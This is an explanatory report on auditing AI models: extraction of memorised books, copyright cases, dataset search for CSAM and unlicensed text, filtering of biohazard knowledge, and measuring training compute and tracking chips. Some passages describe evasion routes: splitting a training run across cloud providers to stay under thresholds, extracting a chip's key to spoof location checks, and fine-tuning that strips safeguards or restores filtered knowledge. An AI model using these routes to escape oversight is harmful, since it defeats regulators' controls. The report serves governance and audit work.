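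A match shows that the words were in the training data, but they may have come from somewhere other than the book. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues still extracted four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These included lines that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which also appear on many websites. Several models had also memorised the same famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. An auditor should look for long matches in parts of a book that aren't quoted elsewhere.

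Even if a model reproduces a complete book, the output does not show where the developer got it. The developer might have bought the book, licensed it or downloaded it from a pirate site, and the output could be identical in each case.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence than a successful one. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table, yet the test extracted almost none of it. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with openings of 50 tokens, but nearly 80% with openings of 800 tokens. GPT-4.1 may have scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but the weights may still hold the rest of the book.

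Extraction could therefore help a regulator catch a developer whose training summary leaves out a source of bestsellers, but it would do little for the author of a book that sold a few thousand copies.

### Are the weights a copy?

Copyright law restricts copying, so it matters whether a model that can reproduce a novel already contains a copy of it. If it does, a developer that publishes the weights distributes the novel with every download. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and Cooper and colleagues note that a court could also order the model destroyed.

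Unlike an ordinary file, a model's weights produce the text only with a certain probability. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that courts will probably take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper find this result unsatisfying as policy, but they think it is the most likely one under current law. Lemley formerly represented AI companies in several of these cases, including *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

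Under a functional test, courts would have to decide how easily a user must be able to extract a passage for the test to be met. A 0.1% chance per attempt is strong scientific evidence of memorisation, but a user would need about 1,000 attempts to get the passage once. The test could also favour developers that keep their weights private, because they can put filters between the model and the user. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat openly published models more harshly.

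American courts have rejected the broad claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. According to Lemley and Cooper, they have not yet faced the narrower question of whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. Two European courts answered it in November 2025, in opposite ways:

- In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which users could obtain with simple prompts. GEMA collects royalties for German songwriters and composers. The court held that both the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in its output infringed copyright. The case was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.
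- In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Both outcomes could be right under a functional test if the lyrics were easy to extract and the photographs were not. But the Munich court took its reasoning further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music, and found that memorising songs in the model was itself a reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the weights to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some information but still count as copies. The judges also considered research on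 extraction. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

Liability for output may not depend on this question. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court has not yet ruled.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

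In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors offered no compelling evidence that Claude could reproduce their books. The judge held in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He did not extend the exception to the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a central library.

*AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books. The case over these copies ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

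The documents and admissions that the court relied on came from discovery, in which American courts can compel a company to hand over internal records and answer questions before trial. No test of the model could have replaced them, because the weights do not show where a book came from, and a book that the company stored but never used for training leaves no trace in them. But discovery helps only if someone brings a case that survives long enough to reach it and the company has kept the records.

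Extraction might matter more in other American cases. Kadrey and other authors lost to Meta in 2025, and that court also noted a lack of persuasive evidence that the model could reproduce their books. Cooper and colleagues add that memorisation varies so much between books that it would be hard to use as evidence in a lawsuit on behalf of all authors. Each author might have to prove that the model had memorised her work.

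### What the Ross ruling decided

On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court became the first to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a now-closed start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database.

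The Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards that product and judged the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

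The court did not decide whether training a chatbot on novels or news is fair use. It pointed out that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. The court also did not consider whether a model's weights can be a copy. The ruling binds federal trial courts in only a few eastern states and the US Virgin Islands, so it does not bind the California courts that decided *Bartz* and the Kadrey case.

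The ruling's wider effect is therefore uncertain. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), a post for an association of copyright owners, treats it as a warning to chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the ruling damages fair use. Lawyers expect other courts to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

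The evidence of copying was in the training material, so the trial judge did not need to test the model. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled questions in the memos. The judge compared each one with the matching question and the original court opinion, and found copying beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 headnotes. Ross did not dispute the copying on appeal.

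## How can harmful or unlicensed material be found in a dataset open to inspection?

The judge in the Ross case could establish copying by comparing the training memos with the headnotes. A regulator who obtains a developer's dataset can make the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale, without inferring anything from the model. The regulator still needs proof that this is the dataset the developer used (see "Can a developer prove how a model was trained?").

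The main obstacle is the size of the datasets. FineWeb, a public collection of web text from 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens and takes up about 44 terabytes. Someone reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 80,000 years to finish it. Auditors therefore have to search with programs, which work far better when the auditor already has a copy or fingerprint of the material.

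### Matching images against a list

Exact copies are the easiest to find. A hash function turns any file into a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. The auditor hashes every file in the dataset and looks up the results in a list of hashes of known illegal images. The lookup is fast, and whoever keeps the list can share it without sharing the images. But changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so a resized or re-saved image will not match.

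Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes. One simple version shrinks the image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. This gives 64 yes-or-no values, few of which change when someone resizes the image. The auditor counts how many differ between two images and treats them as the same picture if the count is below a cut-off, perhaps five. A higher cut-off catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more images that only look similar. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many online platforms use to detect known abuse images, is a more sophisticated perceptual hash.

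### Searching text

Some personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers, is fairly easy to find because it has a recognisable format. A program can detect card numbers by picking out every run of 16 digits and applying the checksum built into real card numbers. Nine out of ten random numbers fail this test. Simple patterns will not catch text that identifies someone indirectly, such as a sentence about the illness of a village's only dentist.

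Finding altered copies of a text requires a measure of similarity. A common method is to break each document into overlapping runs of words, then divide the number of runs that two documents share by the number that occur in either. "The cat sat on the mat today" and "the cat sat on the rug today" each contain five three-word runs. They share three of the seven different runs, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43.

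Checking every pair among a billion documents would take about 500 million billion comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. The program assigns a random number to every run of words and keeps only the lowest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their similarity. The program repeats this 100 times with new random numbers, splits each document's 100 results into 20 groups of five, and compares two documents in full only if all five numbers match in at least one group. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.96% chance of being compared in full. The chance is 25% for the two cat sentences and less than 1% for a pair with a similarity of 0.2. A publisher could use the method to find lightly edited copies of its articles, but it would miss translations and thorough paraphrases.

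An auditor may also want to look up a particular phrase. A suffix array makes this fast by listing every position in the dataset in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part it has left to search. Infini-gram, a search tool from 2024, works this way on datasets of five trillion tokens, which require only about 43 halvings.

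OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses the same technique to find long runs of words in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models that also occur in the training data. It shows the matching documents within seconds. This is useful for spotting copied passages, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned a fact from that document, since another document may have stated the same fact in different words.

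### Looking for material that nobody has listed

New abuse images and unfamiliar dangerous texts are not on any list of known material, so an auditor needs a classifier to find them. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to belong to a category. In a dataset this large, even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes.

Suppose 170 of a dataset's billion images are illegal, and a classifier catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would correctly flag 153 images and wrongly flag about a million. Checking each flagged image for ten seconds would take nearly 2,800 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. Even with a false-positive rate of one in a million, there would be 1,000 wrong flags, more than six for every correct one. An auditor can use a classifier to decide what to check first, but needs another method to confirm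 what it finds.

### How researchers searched LAION-5B

The example's figure of 170 per billion is close to the rate of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that researchers confirmed in a real dataset, LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION. LAION-5B was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions and some automatic ratings. Developers downloaded the images themselves, and the popular image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the dataset.

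People had reported suspicious entries, but nobody had measured the problem. The law generally forbids people to go looking for such images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to search without viewing any. He described the method to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory selected the links that LAION's own ratings marked as most likely to be unsafe. They sent these to PhotoDNA's servers, which fetched the images and compared their perceptual hashes with those of known CSAM.
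2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such images, checked the matches and rejected mistakes.
3. The team used the confirmed matches to find entries with similar content and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, scored images that PhotoDNA had not recognised. The Canadian centre then checked the highest-scoring ones.
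5. The team compared exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

PhotoDNA accepted only five requests a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years. The team therefore had to choose which ones to check. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 similar entries, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

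The study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have received more CSAM than the study found. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times the team's count.

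LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. When it built LAION-5B, it had used keywords and a classifier to filter out some material. Thiel argued that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed all the known CSAM at that stage.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) explains that child-safety organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it already had for the images in its dataset, so nobody had to open a link. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that the Stanford study had confirmed, and removed them all.

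The total number of illegal images remains unknown. LAION overstates its finding when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says this refutes claims of many thousands of links. The figure is an upper bound only for images that were on those lists, and exact hashes miss altered copies of those images. On the other hand, many of the 2,236 links were probably dead.

Because the lists were incomplete, LAION also removed entries that had both a high "unsafe" rating and suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the dataset. A stricter version aimed at pornography in general removed about 176 million.

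None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that thousands of models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and he considered them a greater source of harm than the dataset. It is less clear how much the illegal images contributed to that harm. According to the report, as quoted by 404 Media, they probably had some influence, but a model can also combine what it learned about children and about sexual activity from separate images.

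### Removing links without revealing them

Thiel had hoped to find the illegal links and have them deleted. But public datasets usually come with a record of every change, and that record would have shown people where to find the abuse images. Publishing only hashes of the deleted links would not have solved the problem, because anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have hashed its links and looked for matches.

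LAION hid the links to CSAM among the tens of millions of other entries it removed. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one lacks, without learning which entries led to CSAM. The list of deletions isn't secret, but it is much less useful to an abuser. The method also requires plenty of harmless entries to remove, which a small specialist dataset may not have.

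A regulator who orders a developer to remove illegal material faces the same conflict. The public would like evidence that the developer complied, but the most direct evidence is a list of the removed material, which nobody should publish. A child-safety organisation could check the removals privately and publish only the totals.

### Who is allowed to test

The Stanford team relied on organisations with permission to handle illegal images. Companies that check whether their own models can produce CSAM also risk breaking the law, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets the Secretary of State authorise organisations to test whether a technology can create CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, and gives those organisations a defence against prosecution.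 The UK government has named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

Nobody can use the defence until ministers make detailed regulations and Parliament approves them. The regulations can set safety conditions and make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum's definition of testing covers technology that might create illegal material but does not mention searching training data. An auditor repeating the Stanford study in Britain would therefore probably still need hash lists and the help of an organisation that already has permission to view the images.

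Britain's regulator Ofcom finalised rules in November 2026 that would require large online platforms to detect CSAM in publicly shared content even if nobody has fingerprinted it before, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, but they do not cover training datasets.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

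Some text is legal to own but could help someone develop a biological weapon. It is hard to separate from ordinary science, which uses much of the same vocabulary. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter. A program first searched for words from a list of technical terms and passed every document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of documents with little computation. A classifier was then used to identify which of the remaining documents to remove. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

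In the final stage of training, the word list alone would have removed 9.36% of the documents. The classifier judged nearly half of these to be harmless, so the team discarded only 4.96%.

To measure the effect of filtering, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on related text. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Resistance to fine-tuning matters most for models with published weights, because anyone can fine-tune them.

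Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. The models were also small, and the questions tested only a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the targeted ability more in larger models. The paper also describes Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Researchers have since improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.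 Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they cannot tell how much protection the filtering had provided.

If a developer says it removed hazardous text, an auditor with access to the dataset can run her own filter and examine what it flags. She should expect many false alarms and some disagreement over which biology text counts as hazardous.

### Licences and opt-outs

An article's text rarely shows whether a developer had permission to use it. The auditor has to find out where each item came from and what terms applied there, but datasets often lose this information.

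Suppose a researcher merges three datasets: one that allows any use, one that forbids commercial use, and one of forum posts whose authors were never asked. She uploads the result under a permissive licence, perhaps meaning to license only her own work in compiling it. A company that downloads it sees one licence and assumes it covers everything. Re-LAION-5B also has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but the dataset consists only of links and descriptions, so the licence gives no rights to the linked images.

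The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources in 2023. It reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a dataset's label and has to trace each part back to its original publisher, which takes skilled human work.

For pages copied from the web, an auditor often has to check whether the owner opted out. Owners usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that particular crawlers should not visit. If the dataset records each page's address and the date it was copied, a program can look up an archived copy of the site's robots.txt from that date and check whether it barred the developer's crawler. Without those records, the auditor needs the developer's crawling logs.

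Robots.txt is a crude tool for this purpose. It applies only to the site that hosts it, so it doesn't cover copies of an article on other sites. It also covers only whether a crawler may visit a page, with no standard way to allow the page in search results but not in training data. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, set up a working group to define a common vocabulary for such preferences.

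Many owners state their wishes about crawling only in their terms of service, which software cannot interpret reliably. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative studied C4, a widely used dataset of web text, and found that robots.txt files by then fully restricted about 5% of the text, while terms of service restricted 45%. An automatic check of robots.txt alone would therefore have missed most of the text whose owners objected to crawling. Whether an objection written in prose counts as a valid opt-out is a legal question that cannot be settled by searching the dataset.

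### Checking the EU training summary

An auditor who has the dataset can check much of an EU training summary in an afternoon. A program can count how much text came from each web domain and compare the ranking with the published list. It can also check the dates of the pages against the stated collection period.

Outsiders without the dataset can do less. Website owners can search their server logs for the crawlers named in the summary, although this would miss a crawler using a false name. Anyone can search the large public datasets listed in the summary, if they are still available. If a novel is in one of them, the developer may have trained on it, or may have removed it first, since developers usually filter public datasets before training.

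Omissions are harder to catch. A developer could leave a pirated library out of its summary and still publish an accurate list of web domains, which would not reveal the missing books. The summary describes private datasets only in general terms, so an outsider cannot search those either. A rightsholder who wants to see the data would probably need a court order.

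## How can a regulator measure the computing power behind a model?

Computing power is easier to check from outside than training data. A developer can keep a dataset on its own disks where nobody else sees it, but a large training run needs thousands of chips that another company made, often in a data centre that another company owns. A regulator can estimate the computing power behind a model from the model's design and from the machines, then compare the results. Both estimates depend on records, and even accurate records may leave out some chips.

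### Estimating from the model's design

One formula gives a good approximation for most language models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations the chips perform for each parameter and each token. To predict the next token, they multiply the parameter by a number passing through the model and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. They then work backwards from the error in the prediction, which takes four more operations: one multiplication and one addition to find how the parameter should change, and another of each to pass the error back to the previous layer.

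A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in the rescinded American order.

An auditor who has the weights can count the parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm because the weights do not record it. A developer that reports half the tokens it used also halves the estimate of computing power.

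### Checking against the machines

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, the example above would take 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 25 million chip-hours. A developer with 16,000 chips would need about 65 days.

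Suppose the developer's records show 25 million chip-hours, but it declares only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Each chip would then have averaged only 10^14 useful operations per second, a tenth of its maximum. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or small experiments, but the auditor can now ask the developer to account for the low rate.

Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek both published enough about models they released in 2024 for anyone to try this check:

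| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| FLOP, from the formula | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.7 million |
| Implied FLOP per chip per second | 3.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

The implied rates are plausible and almost identical. But the developers supplied all of these figures, so the agreement shows only that each set is internally consistent.

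The check is also imprecise, because useful rates vary with the size of the cluster and the skill of the engineers, and newer chips run much faster when they use numbers with fewer bits. An auditor who does not know these details could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate from either the hardware or the model's design, and tolerate an error of 30%. A cross-check can expose a developer that declares a quarter of the true total, but not one that underreports by a tenth to stay below the threshold.

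### What the formula misses

The table lists 37 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, out of a total of 671 billion, because the formula counts only the parameters used to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Using the full 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

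An auditor who counts only the original 15 trillion training tokens would miss the computation used for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens and trains on a quarter of them, the writing adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the training adds 6 × 10^24, raising the total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

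Developers also use models to write synthetic training data. A recital in the AI Act includes this computation in the total, along with fine-tuning before release. It does not mention the computation used to train the model that wrote the data, which matters for distillation, where a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's output. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and a 400-billion-parameter model wrote one trillion of them. Training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and writing the data takes 0.8 × 10^24. The total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, even though the small model may have picked up many abilities from a model far above the threshold. If the developer bought the text from another company's chatbot, it probably cannot calculate the computation used to write the data, because it does not know how large the chatbot's model is.

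Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Most fine-tuning falls far below either number. The rule is easy to apply, but a small amount of fine-tuning can still remove a model's safeguards.

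### Who holds the records

Three kinds of company hold useful records. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know how many chips each customer used and for how long. Developers have the most detailed logs, including the number of training tokens, but they also have the strongest reason to misreport them.

Cloud providers' records are attractive to a regulator because they already exist for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, just as they already require banks to check customers' identities and record payments. They argue that a provider could work out how much computation a customer used, and probably whether it was for training, without reading the customer's code or data (see "Can a regulator tell whether a chip is training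 a model or running one?"). The provider could not tell what data the customer trained on or which safety tests the customer ran.

This works less well for the largest developers, several of which own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use, so that a developer cannot escape them by being its own supplier. But then the company keeping the records has an interest in what they show. An auditor would want to compare those records with evidence the company doesn't control, such as the chip maker's deliveries or the electricity bills.

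### Identity checks and divided runs

A usage record has little value if the customer's name is false. Executive Order 14110 directed the US government to require cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers at the same scale, but the plan lapsed with the order.

Checks on customers have since returned through export controls. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies getting round chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies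 with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. To apply the rule, a data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns them.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. At the useful rate assumed above, they would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

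A customer could try to stay below any such limit by dividing its work. If a developer splits the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run equally among four cloud providers, each one sees 9 × 10^24 and has no reason to report it to a regulator that uses the EU threshold. The developer could use the providers one after another, training for a few weeks at each and then copying the weights and the training software's other working files to the next. The weights take up only 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training at several sites at once is harder because the chips normally exchange results after every step, but researchers have developed methods that let distant sites exchange results hundreds of times less often.

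The American rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that work as a single whole by sharing resources and workloads over a network. This should catch an operator that splits a customer's chips between two of its own buildings. It may not catch a customer that rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated companies, none of which can see the others' records. A regulator could catch this by collecting reports from every provider at a much lower threshold and adding up each customer's totals. Those reports would cover many more harmless customers, and the method would still fail if the customer rented through shell companies that the identity checks did not connect.

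### Registering and inspecting chips

Rental records cover only chips that someone admits to having. A chip registry would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory. Owners would report every sale, move and disposal.

A registry of AI chips is feasible because the market for them is concentrated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A registry could therefore exclude the chips in phones, cars and ordinary computers.

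Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the 10,000 chips registered at a site are missing, an inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The visit has to be a surprise, because an owner with enough notice could borrow chips from another site or move equipment it does not want the inspector to see.

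### Checking location by signal delay

A regulator can also check where a chip is without sending anyone. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

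Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. For a server in Singapore, that range includes peninsular Malaysia but not Hainan island in southern China, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A reply from Hainan through fibre would take almost 20 milliseconds. Radio links are about one and a half times as fast as fibre, so a cautious regulator might use a radius of 1,500 km.

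Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the test can prove that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, since cables take detours and busy networks delay traffic. To avoid false alarms, the regulator needs servers near every approved data centre, and they must be very close if the data centre is near a border. A chip in Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so the server would need a reply within a millisecond or two.

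The most serious attack is to extract the key from a chip. The attacker can then leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the server while the chip runs elsewhere. The result is therefore only as reliable as the hardware protecting the key (see "What can a trusted execution environment prove?"). If a chip does not answer, the regulator cannot tell whether it is switched off, broken, disconnected or hidden.

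### The American bills and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of chip tracking. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text and notes that it permits several mechanisms, including signal-based location checks and periodic inspections. The bill does not require the inspections to be random or unannounced.

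The industry has given mixed signals about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could make location checks work, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

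On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The tracking requirements remain a proposal until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

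Nvidia already has software that can do part of the job. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for monitoring the health, performance and location of chips in data centres. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was generally available and free. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

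That is a small share of the world's AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a leading developer might use more than 100,000 chips to train a single system. The new requirement will increase the number of chips running the software, but it applies to companies that buy from Nvidia openly, and smugglers have no reason to install the software. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

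### Backdoors and surveillance

Critics of tracking argue that any function that lets an outsider contact a chip weakens its security, because if a government can use it, a hacker or a hostile state might learn to use it too. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia argued that summer that building in "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would be a gift to hackers.

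A location check does not need a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a random number for the regulator to learn roughly how far away it is. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that Nvidia says its location software has no such switch. The code is also open source, so customers can inspect what it sends. These are good reasons to doubt that tracking means remote control, although any extra software can contain bugs that an attacker could exploit.

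O'Gara and colleagues discuss pairing location checks with a way to deactivate chips found in a forbidden country, and describe chips that would stop working without a current licence. Buyers and foreign governments could still reasonably fear that a chip with a location check today will later be given one of these kill switches. The case against kill switches is much stronger than the case against location checks, and a law that clearly separated the two would be easier to defend.

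O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could also help governments monitor citizens or expose companies' trade secrets. A regulator who only needs to know which country a chip is in can accept a rough location and delete the exact timings. Fleet software that also records performance reveals much more about the customer's business. But reliable location checks might persuade the United States to let more countries buy chips, since it would have less reason to restrict a whole region because of a few smugglers.

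### Chips that nobody declared

Records of declared chips do not cover smuggled ones, so a developer can account for every hour on its registered chips, pass every location check, and still train another model on unrecorded chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting its AI chips. Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing them.

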